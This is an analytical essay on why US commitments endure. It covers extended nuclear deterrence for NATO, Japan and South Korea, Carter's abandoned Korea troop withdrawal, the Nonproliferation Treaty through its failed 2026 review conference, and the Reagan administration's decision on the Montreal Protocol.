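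American leaders have made the nuclear promise in other documents. In August 1975 Gerald Ford and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Miki, said in a joint statement that the American commitment to defend Japan covered nuclear as well as conventional attacks. American and South Korean defense ministers have referred to the nuclear umbrella or extended deterrence in their annual communiqués since 1978. Australian governments have described their reliance on American nuclear forces in their defense white papers.

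Since 1994 most administrations have also published a Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out what American nuclear weapons are for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all argued for strengthening extended deterrence in their reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022. The reviews are not binding, and each new administration can write a different one or none at all.

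The nuclear promise is a political commitment attached to a binding treaty. A president would have to give a year's notice to leave the treaty with South Korea, but could withdraw the nuclear promise immediately in a speech. No president has done so, which suggests that the promise didn't need to be in the treaty to last. But every ally with an explicit nuclear promise also has a defense treaty, so it is uncertain whether such a promise would last without one. Taiwan, whose treaty ended in 1980, has only a statute that leaves the American response to an attack deliberately unclear.

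### Bombs, planning groups and exercises

The United States has surrounded the promise with weapons and committees, though much more thickly in Europe than in Asia.

| Ally | Year of defense treaty | Main forum for nuclear matters | US nuclear weapons based there now |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members | 1949 | Nuclear Planning Group, created in 1966 | In several countries |
| Australia | 1951 | Strategic Policy Dialogue | None |
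| South Korea | 1953 | Nuclear Consultative Group, created in 2023 | None |
| Japan | 1960 | Extended Deterrence Dialogue, begun in 2010 | None |

During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. The United States had more than 7,000 of them in Europe by the early 1970s. About 100 remain, by outside estimates, all B61 bombs dropped from aircraft. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, some would go to allied air forces in a war. American personnel guard the bombs in peacetime, and pilots from countries such as Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands train to deliver them. An ally could not use one unless the American president released it.

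The Nuclear Planning Group gives allies a say in NATO's nuclear policy. NATO created it in 1966, after a plan for a jointly owned nuclear fleet had failed. Defense ministers from every member except France meet to discuss doctrine, deployments and when NATO might use nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) credits nuclear sharing with helping to dissuade Cold War allies from building their own bombs.

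These arrangements are expensive and slow to change. The newest version of the bomb, the B61-12, took ten years and about $10 billion to develop, with broad support from both parties, according to Perry World House's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*. Host countries are also replacing the aircraft. Germany ordered 35 American F-35s in 2022, mainly to remain part of nuclear sharing. The sale benefited Lockheed Martin, which makes the plane, but it followed from a commitment that was already decades old.

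The United States also once kept many nuclear weapons in Asia. The number in South Korea peaked at about 1,000 in the mid-1960s, according to Perry World House. George H. W. Bush removed the last of them in 1991, and the guarantee has since depended on submarines, missiles and bombers based elsewhere. Asian allies have no equivalent of nuclear sharing, so the United States relies more on consultation to reassure them. At a congressional hearing in 2023, former officials called consultation the "software" of deterrence, as opposed to the "hardware".

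The dialogue with Japan began in 2010, as the Obama administration was retiring a nuclear-armed cruise missile that some Japanese officials had counted on to protect Japan. Diplomats and officers from the two countries discuss nuclear policy, visit each other's bases and run tabletop exercises, in which they talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis.

South Korea asked for stronger assurances. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that the country might have to build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In the Washington Declaration, which Biden and Yoon adopted that April, the United States promised to consult South Korea about possible nuclear use on the peninsula and to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea restated its pledge not to build nuclear weapons. The declaration is not legally binding, and the American president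 alone still decides whether to use a nuclear weapon.

The U.S.-South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group first met in Seoul in July 2023. The White House's *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2023) warned that a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would bring the end of the regime. An American submarine armed with nuclear missiles docked in Busan on the day of the meeting, the first such visit in about four decades. According to The Korea Times (2026), the group has since let South Korea take part in nuclear planning for a war on the peninsula and in planning how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear mission.

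Congress has also supported the nuclear umbrella. Trump's 2018 review proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, partly to reassure allies in Asia, and Biden's 2022 review canceled it. In the defense authorization act for 2024, a Republican House and a Democratic Senate ordered the Navy to develop the missile anyway. The same act forbids a president to leave NATO on his own.

### Whether treaties or deployed weapons prevent attacks

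Political scientists distinguish two ways to make a promise believable. A government can tie its hands by committing itself in public, so that backing down would hurt it, or it can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on moving weapons to the ally's territory. Treaties mostly tie a government's hands, while bombs stationed overseas are mostly a sunk cost.

In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser tested whether a potential attacker was less likely to start a military conflict with a country that had a nuclear-armed ally, and whether nuclear weapons on that country's soil lowered the risk further. They assembled data on every known foreign deployment of nuclear weapons by the United States and other nuclear powers from 1950 to 2000, then examined pairs of countries year by year. Countries with a formal alliance with a nuclear power suffered significantly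 fewer attacks, but hosting nuclear weapons brought no detectable extra protection. In a 2014 summary for LSE, Fuhrmann and Sechser concluded that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe was "particularly weak".

The finding about deployments is less secure than the finding about alliances. The United States put its weapons where it most feared an attack, as in West Germany and South Korea. If those countries would otherwise have faced more attacks than other allies, a similar rate of attack could mean that the weapons worked. Some deployments were also secret, so they couldn't signal much to an enemy. The alliance finding may be biased in the other direction, because governments may sign treaties mainly with countries they would have defended anyway. Most nuclear powers also have strong conventional forces, so it is hard to say how much of the protection was nuclear.

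A later study by DiGiuseppe, a political scientist at Leiden University, examined military spending, since a country that trusts its protector should feel able to spend less on its own defense. American alliances on their own had a negligible effect on allies' military budgets, but allies spent less where the United States added other signals of support. Their rivals also spent less, which suggests that they were watching those signals too.

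The two studies are compatible if Healey was roughly right, because a treaty may be enough to make an attacker hesitate, while an ally deciding whether to buy more tanks wants further evidence. Neither study measures how long a commitment lasts. But if deploying nuclear weapons abroad adds little to deterrence, a president can withdraw them and still keep the promise, as George H. W. Bush did in South Korea.

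### Jimmy Carter's plan to leave South Korea

In the 1976 presidential campaign, a year after the fall of Saigon, Jimmy Carter promised to withdraw American ground forces from South Korea in stages. The United States had about 40,000 troops there, including about 32,000 in ground units. The main combat force, the Second Infantry Division, was stationed between Seoul and the North Korean border. A North Korean invasion would have killed Americans in the first hours, which made it easier to believe that a president would fight, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

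Carter thought that South Korea was rich and populous enough to defend itself on the ground if American aircraft and ships stayed. He also disliked the dictatorship of its president, Park Chung Hee. Within a week of taking office he ordered a review of Korea policy, which examined how to withdraw American ground troops and left little room to question whether to withdraw them. A directive in May 1977 scheduled at least 6,000 troops to leave by the end of 1978, at least 9,000 more by the middle of 1980, and the rest after that. He planned to remove the nuclear weapons as well. The defense treaty and, officially, the nuclear umbrella would have stayed in force.

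The military objected first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended removing only 7,000 troops by 1982. In May 1977 Major General John Singlaub, the chief of staff of American forces in Korea, told the *Washington Post* that the withdrawal would lead to war. Carter recalled him, but Singlaub repeated his views to a congressional committee, giving opponents a prominent public supporter. Japan's government was also alarmed because it regarded the troops in Korea as part of its own defense.

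Many members of Congress opposed Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea, and in June the Senate voted that the president and Congress should decide Korea policy jointly. But Congress was also investigating South Korean agents for bribing its members, and it was reluctant to approve the $800 million in military equipment that Carter had promised Park as compensation. Even supporters of the withdrawal thought the equipment should arrive before the soldiers left. In April 1978 Carter cut that year's withdrawal of combat troops from a brigade to one battalion.

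New intelligence gave opponents their best argument. John Armstrong, a civilian analyst for the Army, had been counting North Korean tanks in aerial photographs since 1975 and had found far more than the official estimates showed. The Army gave him a larger team, which extended the count to all of the North's ground forces. The results, which leaked in January 1979, put the North Korean army at least a third above earlier estimates, with much of it close to the border. Carter was suspicious because the figures suited his generals so well, but he could not disprove them.

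By the time Carter met Park in Seoul at the end of June 1979, nearly all of his senior foreign policy advisers wanted him to stop the withdrawal of US troops from South Korea. Park lectured him on the subject, and Carter was so angry that he came close to insisting on the withdrawal. His aides talked him out of it. On July 20 he suspended the removal of combat troops until 1981, by which time Ronald Reagan was president. Reagan told Park's successor that the troops would stay.

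Only about 3,000 soldiers had left South Korea, including one combat battalion. By most accounts, several hundred nuclear weapons also left in these years, with much less argument. To calm the South Koreans, in 1978 the two countries created a Combined Forces Command under an American general, and their defense ministers mentioned the nuclear umbrella in their communiqué for the first time.

No law prevented Carter from carrying out the withdrawal. He was commander in chief, he had campaigned on it, and his party controlled both houses of Congress. His own officials and officers delayed him until estimates of the North Korean army's size had risen. This is strong evidence for institutional embedding, although the plan might have survived if the army had turned out to be smaller than expected.

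### New Zealand's lost guarantee

New Zealand lost its guarantee. In 1984 its voters elected a Labour government under David Lange that had promised to ban ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so it could not comply with the ban without abandoning that policy. In early 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. The United States canceled joint exercises and restricted intelligence sharing, and in August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS.

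Reagan did not end the ANZUS treaty or ask the Senate to vote. The treaty formally remains in force, and the United States and Australia still treat it as binding between them. But having a treaty did not protect New Zealand once Washington decided that New Zealand had stopped doing its share.

### The umbrella in Trump's second term

As a candidate in 2016, Trump suggested that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. A month after his first inauguration, he and Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, issued a statement in which the United States promised to defend Japan with nuclear as well as conventional forces. Trump made a similar promise in a statement with a later prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, in February 2025, soon after returning to office.

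The future of the Nuclear Consultative Group, which Biden had created, was less clear. The group met in January 2025, ten days before Trump's inauguration, and did not meet again for eleven months. In the meantime, South Korea's governing party also changed, after parliament impeached Yoon and Lee Jae Myung won the election to replace him. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the nuclear commitment and praised the group's work, according to the U.S. Department of War's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea under Trump's 2nd term* (2025) reported that the group met again in December. After the meeting, the Department of War called the group "an enduring bilateral consultative body."

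The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 is harder to reconcile with these statements. It promises a nuclear deterrent "capable of addressing the strategic threats to our country" but does not mention extended deterrence. In *Parsing the New National Defense Strategy* (2026), Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, calls this a break with every administration since the Second World War. The administration has also said it will not publish a separate Nuclear Posture Review, where earlier administrations set out the policy. The strategy says South Korea can take "primary responsibility" for deterring the North, with "critical but more limited U.S. support", as Axios reports in *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026).

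In February, Colby gave NATO's defense ministers an assurance missing from the strategy. "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent," he said, while Europeans take over most of the conventional defense (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*). His prepared August speech to the allies about the review of American forces in Europe did not mention nuclear weapons.

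Colby's division of labor requires fewer American troops, but it may make the nuclear promise harder to believe. With fewer Americans in the path of an invasion, a president would have less reason to join the war, and deterrence would depend more on the nuclear threat. Supporters can answer that stronger European and South Korean armies would make an invasion less likely to succeed, so a president would be less likely to face that choice. Carter made much the same argument about South Korea. Congress is again skeptical of troop cuts there. The defense authorization act for 2026 restricted the use of its funds to reduce American forces in the country below 28,500.

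The routine work has continued. In June 2026, US and Japanese officials met in Tokyo and ran what they called a "routine tabletop exercise", and the United States repeated its promise to defend Japan with the full range of its capabilities, "including nuclear", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026). The Nuclear Consultative Group met in Seoul the same week, and U.S. Forces Korea's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026) uses nearly the same words about South Korea. The United States and South Korea also signed rules for protecting the secret information they share, which suggests they expect the group to continue.

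Trump's own conduct is less predictable. In August he made a friendly overture to the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and criticized South Korea, which worried analysts quoted in CNA's *South Korea and US vow close cooperation on North Korea* (2026). In October the two defense ministers postponed their annual meeting, where the consultative group was due to report, until early 2027 (Bahk, *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027*, 2026). They had already moved it from October to November and then to December. The group itself has kept to its timetable, and its seventh meeting is due in Washington on December 7 and 8 (The Korea Herald, *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence*, 2026).

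Some European allies are looking for additional protection. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a "forward deterrence" strategy that involves France's neighbors. None of these governments has asked the United States to withdraw its nuclear bombs.

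## The Nonproliferation Treaty since 1968

American protection gives allies a reason not to build their own nuclear weapons. The Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) makes that restraint a legal duty and extends it to almost every country. It opened for signature on July 1, 1968, entered into force in March 1970, and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

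### The bargain

The treaty treats its members unequally. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. All other countries must join as non-nuclear states, so India could not join without giving up its weapons.

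Non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their civilian nuclear programs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material from civilian plants goes into bombs. In return, Article IV recognizes these members' "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and promises them access to equipment and technical knowledge. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

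The treaty places fewer duties on the United States than on non-nuclear states. Article I forbids it to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help a non-nuclear state acquire them. It may export nuclear material and specialized equipment to non-nuclear states only if the IAEA can inspect the material. The treaty doesn't require the United States to open its own plants to inspection, but it lets the agency inspect some civilian ones under an offer that Lyndon Johnson made in 1967 to reassure other countries.

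The treaty's terms make withdrawal easy. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance, but it alone decides whether they are serious enough. Only North Korea has announced a withdrawal. In January 2003 it argued that it owed just one more day's notice, because it had suspended an earlier notice in 1993 a day before it took effect. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) reports that the other parties had still issued no statement on the withdrawal.

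An American president could leave the NPT in a quarter of the time it takes to leave NATO, and Congress has passed no law against doing so. Something other than the difficulty of leaving must therefore explain the treaty's survival.

### From Johnson to Nixon

The United States did not always want such a treaty. In the 1950s and early 1960s it favored sharing nuclear weapons more widely with allies and proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. Miller (2015) argues that China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, changed this policy. Officials had thought they could confine the spread of nuclear weapons to friendly countries. After the test they feared that each new nuclear power would lead others to seek weapons, and they decided to oppose new nuclear powers everywhere.

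Johnson appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, better known as the Gilpatric Committee, within weeks of China's nuclear test. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, chaired it. Its ten members included Eisenhower's CIA director, Allen Dulles, and his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky. The members began with different opinions, but in their unanimous report of January 1965 they warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". If India or Japan matched China by building a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt might follow, and then Germany.

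The committee recommended the widest possible nonproliferation treaty and "strong pressure" on important countries to join. It wanted the government to start at once, without waiting to settle the future of the allied nuclear fleet. It also thought other countries were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race, so it proposed a test ban and cuts of perhaps 30 percent in American and Soviet missiles and bombers. Article VI of the treaty later included a much vaguer version of this idea.

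Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, according to a memorandum to Johnson quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Johnson kept the report secret, and the White House never issued the directive the committee had drafted to carry it out. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates it as the most important government report on arms control to get so little notice. It is hard to say how much the report influenced Johnson, but he eventually followed its main recommendation. In May 1966 the Senate voted 84 to 0 to support efforts toward a treaty. Later that year the administration gave up the allied fleet, which the Soviet Union had refused to accept, and the two governments agreed on the main prohibitions.

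Johnson signed the treaty on July 1, 1968, and sent it to the Senate the following week. In August the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, said he supported the treaty's aims but opposed approving it so soon after the invasion, and the Senate adjourned without voting. Johnson considered recalling senators after the election but dropped the idea when Nixon did not support it.

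The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it when the presidency next changed parties, and Nixon could have ended American participation by doing nothing. Instead he asked the Senate for its consent on February 5, 1969, sixteen days after taking office. The Senate gave it on March 13, by 83 votes to 15.

*Eight Lost Years*, a history of nonproliferation policy under Nixon and Gerald Ford, describes the Nixon administration as initially skeptical of the treaty. On the day Nixon wrote to the Senate, his staff issued a secret memorandum telling officials not to press other countries, West Germany in particular, to join. He kept the commitment he had inherited but put little effort into making it work. He had little reason to reject it, since the negotiations were over, senators of both parties supported the treaty, and he wanted arms talks with the Soviet Union.

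### Gavin's argument for a constant aim

The historian Francis Gavin sees more continuity in US policy than policies like Nixon's suggest. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that since 1945 the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, stop or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among friends as well as enemies. It wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom to act abroad, which new nuclear powers could restrict. Gavin counts the treaty as one of several tools it used, along with alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action.

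The US commitment to nonproliferation has lasted under presidents with very different views of treaties, and the 1970s provide some of the best evidence of this. South Korea had arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel. Gerald Ford's administration pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase, and it did in early 1976. Ford and then Jimmy Carter put similar pressure on Taiwan. Both governments depended on American protection, and neither president was willing to let them pursue a nuclear weapons program under it.

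But the United States has often accepted a new nuclear power when it had more urgent goals. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collects several historians' doubts about Gavin's argument. Leopoldo Nuti wrote that it slightly overemphasizes continuity, and that Cold War strategy took priority over nonproliferation whenever the two clashed. Hal Brands pointed to Pakistan, whose help the United States needed when the Soviet Union invaded neighboring Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, explained that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being".

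*Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) partly defends Gavin. It finds that the United States did try to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, and that when it failed, it tried to keep them from testing or taking further steps. Nixon, for instance, stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT in 1969, by most accounts on the understanding that Israel would not test or announce its weapons.

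The evidence fits a weaker version of Gavin's claim. Presidents of both parties have consistently preferred fewer nuclear powers, but how much they would sacrifice to prevent a new one has varied a great deal. The steady preference was enough to keep the United States in a treaty that it could honor with little sacrifice.

### Export laws and inspectors

The main American laws on nuclear exports partly predate the treaty. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States must sign a cooperation agreement with another country before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied reactor using American heavy water, both of which were supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The vote was 411 to 0 in the House and 88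 to 3 in the Senate.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 sets stricter conditions on nuclear exports than the NPT does. The treaty requires that the IAEA be able to inspect whatever the United States exports, but the act requires a country without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities before it can buy American reactors or fuel, even if it never joined the treaty. The country must also get American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material from the United States, and it loses its American supplies if it tests a nuclear weapon. These rules would remain law if a president withdrew from the treaty.

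The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 allows waivers. In 1980 Carter used one to send uranium to India, which had refused full inspections. The House voted to stop the shipment, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it. American exporters complained that the act would drive customers to French and West German competitors, so their profits don't explain why Congress supported it.

The IAEA, based in Vienna, grew out of a proposal by Eisenhower and began work in 1957. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget. In 1982 the Reagan administration suspended US participation for several months after the agency's annual conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, but resumed it once it was sure that Israel could take part. The agency was not on Donald Trump's January 2026 list of organizations the United States would leave. It is one of the few international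 organizations that the administration has wanted to act more aggressively, at least in Iran.

Article X required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for an indefinite extension, and the parties agreed to one without a vote on May 11, 1995. Non-nuclear countries gave up the chance to make each renewal depend on progress toward disarmament. In exchange, the nuclear powers accepted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and a set of disarmament goals that included a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States did not need another Senate vote because the Senate had approved the extension procedure in 1969.

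### How much the treaty asks of the United States

Perhaps the NPT has lasted because it restricts other countries much more than the United States. More than 180 members have renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States keeps its own. A president who left the treaty would gain little except the right to transfer nuclear weapons to other countries, and would make it easier for others to leave and build their own. By contrast, George W. Bush and Trump each withdrew from a treaty with Moscow that limited American weapons.

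The American record on non-transfer supports this explanation. The United States has not given a nuclear weapon to another country since the treaty took effect. It leases Trident missiles to Britain, but Britain builds its own warheads. The prohibition suits American interests because any additional nuclear power could draw the United States into a war or deter it from intervening.

The one serious dispute over Article I concerns the US nuclear bombs in Europe that allied pilots would drop in a war. The Johnson administration told the Senate that the treaty allowed this arrangement because the United States kept control of the weapons in peacetime. It argued that the treaty would no longer apply if the allies decided to go to war. Critics answer that training non-nuclear countries to use the bombs defeats the purpose of Article I. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, several Western European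 governments defended the practice as consistent with "the letter" of the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*.

The United States has done worse on Article VI, which could require it to give something up. American officials cite the reduction of the stockpile from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 as evidence of good faith, but most of the cuts came after the Cold War, when the military had less use for the weapons. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* notes that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and concludes that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

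India tests the commitment differently because the United States loosened a rule that mainly restrained other countries. In 2005 George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested weapons again in 1998. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection and kept the rest for military or other uses. Congress amended the export rules for India in 2006. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, to make an exception too. Congress then approved the cooperation agreement by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

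Bush's officials argued that the nuclear deal with India brought more reactors under inspection and complied with the treaty, since the IAEA would inspect whatever India bought. Opponents replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that India was getting the main benefit of joining the treaty without giving up its weapons. Both arguments had merit, but the deal clearly departed from the policy of the 1978 act. Majorities in both parties had supported strict rules, but they backed an exception for India once they wanted it as a partner against China.

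The idea that the NPT asks little of the United States therefore explains its formal survival fairly well. It works less well as a general rule, because NATO obliges the United States to defend 31 other countries and has lasted longer. Scholars disagree about whether other members will accept such an unequal treaty indefinitely. Gavin (2019) argues in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* that recent research undermines the view of the treaty as a grand bargain by showing how hard the United States worked to keep countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. If American pressure and protection were the main reasons for their restraint, neglecting Article VI may do limited damage. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, takes the opposite view, and warned in May 2026 that the nuclear powers were wrong to expect others to keep their promises regardless.

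### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's parties meet about every five years to review how well it is working. They try to agree on a final document by consensus, so any one country can block it. Six of the first ten conferences ended without agreement, according to PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026). In 2015 the Obama administration blocked the document over a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to language on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

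The eleventh conference opened in New York on April 27, 2026, during a fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran, a non-nuclear party to the NPT. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, including sites under IAEA safeguards. The 2026 war began eight months later (Mukhatzhanova 2026, *War in the Middle East*). On the conference's first day, the American delegation objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents.

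*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the negotiations broke down. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut his draft from 13 pages to eight, removing passages that divided delegations. The United States insisted on keeping a paragraph, still in the draft, declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its inspected facilities. On May 22 Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision.

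*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed. Iran was one problem. Another was that the five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. By the last day, many non-nuclear governments no longer cared much whether the draft passed. In the final version, the five were asked only for "constructive dialogue", and an earlier paragraph on nuclear sharing and the nuclear umbrella was gone.

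The American representative said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and blamed Iran for holding the treaty's members "hostage". He added that the world might have seen "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process". The parties still plan to meet in 2031.

A failed conference doesn't change anyone's legal obligations, and inspections don't depend on a final document, so some diplomats argued beforehand that the outcome mattered little. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing" because a treaty also needs its members to agree on its purpose. The treaty gained members after the failed conferences of the 1980s and 1990s, which suggests some caution about this warning. But the parties could point to new American and Soviet arms agreements in those decades, and they have no such agreements to point to now.

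The attacks on Iran are harder to judge. The NPT's text does not forbid a nuclear power to attack an inspected site, so the United States did not violate it by bombing one, though it may have broken other laws. Gavin's theory, which includes preventive force among the ways to stop proliferation, predicts such attacks. They may have set back Iran's program, but they also worked against the treaty meant to stop proliferation. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the first attacks, and inspectors lost track of much of its enriched uranium. Other countries may conclude that accepting inspections offers little protection from attack.

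### Testing and enrichment

Since late 2025 the administration has also loosened two older restraints while remaining in the treaty. On October 30, 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States last set off a nuclear explosion in 1992 and had not resumed explosive testing when the review conference met.

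At the conference, an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. The US delegation tried to remove language supporting the test ban treaty from the draft, but the treaty's many supporters kept it in. The day before the conference ended, the United States joined Britain and France in endorsing better monitoring to ensure that nuclear powers conduct no explosive tests, even small ones. The NPT does not prohibit testing, but resuming it would violate the promises that helped secure the 1995 extension and would be hard to reconcile with Article VI.

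The other change concerns uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. American governments have tried to limit its spread since the 1970s. In a 2009 agreement, for instance, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing to get access to American nuclear technology. In November 2025, however, the Trump administration said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. That month it also announced that it had completed negotiations on nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. Documents sent to Congress suggested that the Saudi agreement might allow enrichment there, although Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said in 2018 that his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

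Article IV permits civilian enrichment under inspection, so neither arrangement would by itself violate the NPT. But the administration was offering friendly governments a technology that it demanded Iran give up. Congress can review a cooperation agreement under the Atomic Energy Act, but one that meets the act's standards takes effect unless both houses vote to block it by margins large enough to override a veto.

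## The Montreal Protocol from Reagan to Obama

Unlike the Nonproliferation Treaty, which mostly restricts other countries, the Montreal Protocol required American companies to stop producing an entire class of widely used chemicals. The United States has still stayed in it through six changes in the president's party.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, filled foam and cleaned circuit boards. They are so stable that they drift up intact to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In 1985 British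 scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments had adopted a convention in Vienna that March, but it only committed them to cooperate on research and left any limits on chemicals to a later agreement.

### Why Reagan agreed to a treaty

Ronald Reagan had promised to reduce regulation, and his advisers disagreed about whether to support limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The State Department under George Shultz and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Lee Thomas wanted deep cuts. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the Commerce Department, the budget office and the White House science office. In early 1987, with negotiations already under way, his side reopened the question of whether the science justified any cuts, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate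 Hero* (2024).

The president's Council of Economic Advisers gave the treaty's supporters a cost-benefit argument that suited a conservative administration. It estimated that freezing CFC production and then cutting it by 20 percent would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. It valued those lives at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million each after discounting future benefits, and put the cost at no more than $13 billion. A further cut of 30 percent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion (Moore's *Ozone Background Paper*, 1987).

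These figures depended on uncertain models of the atmosphere and on the assumption that people would not protect themselves better from the sun. But the estimated benefits of the freeze and first cut were about 100 times the costs, so they would have justified the policy even if the council had overestimated them tenfold. The estimate also left out cataracts, nonfatal cancers and every death outside the United States. The treaty therefore looked like a good bargain for the United States even counting only the benefits to Americans, provided that other countries also made cuts.

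In talking points for a June 18 meeting with Reagan, the Council of Economic Advisers admitted that it had been "initially skeptical" and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. It also warned that if the talks failed, Congress or the courts might impose controls on American companies alone (*Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). Congress had given the EPA authority over ozone-depleting chemicals in 1977, and the agency had banned CFCs in most aerosols the following year. The Senate had already called for an automatic 50 percent cut. Without a treaty, American companies would therefore probably have faced regulation that their foreign competitors escaped.

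Reagan wrote in his diary that day that he didn't "have the answers". Within six days he had initialed his choices on an options memorandum from the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet group handling the issue. He chose to make the additional 30 percent cut automatic unless two thirds of the treaty's parties voted to stop it. The State Department and the EPA wanted this option, but the other agencies objected.

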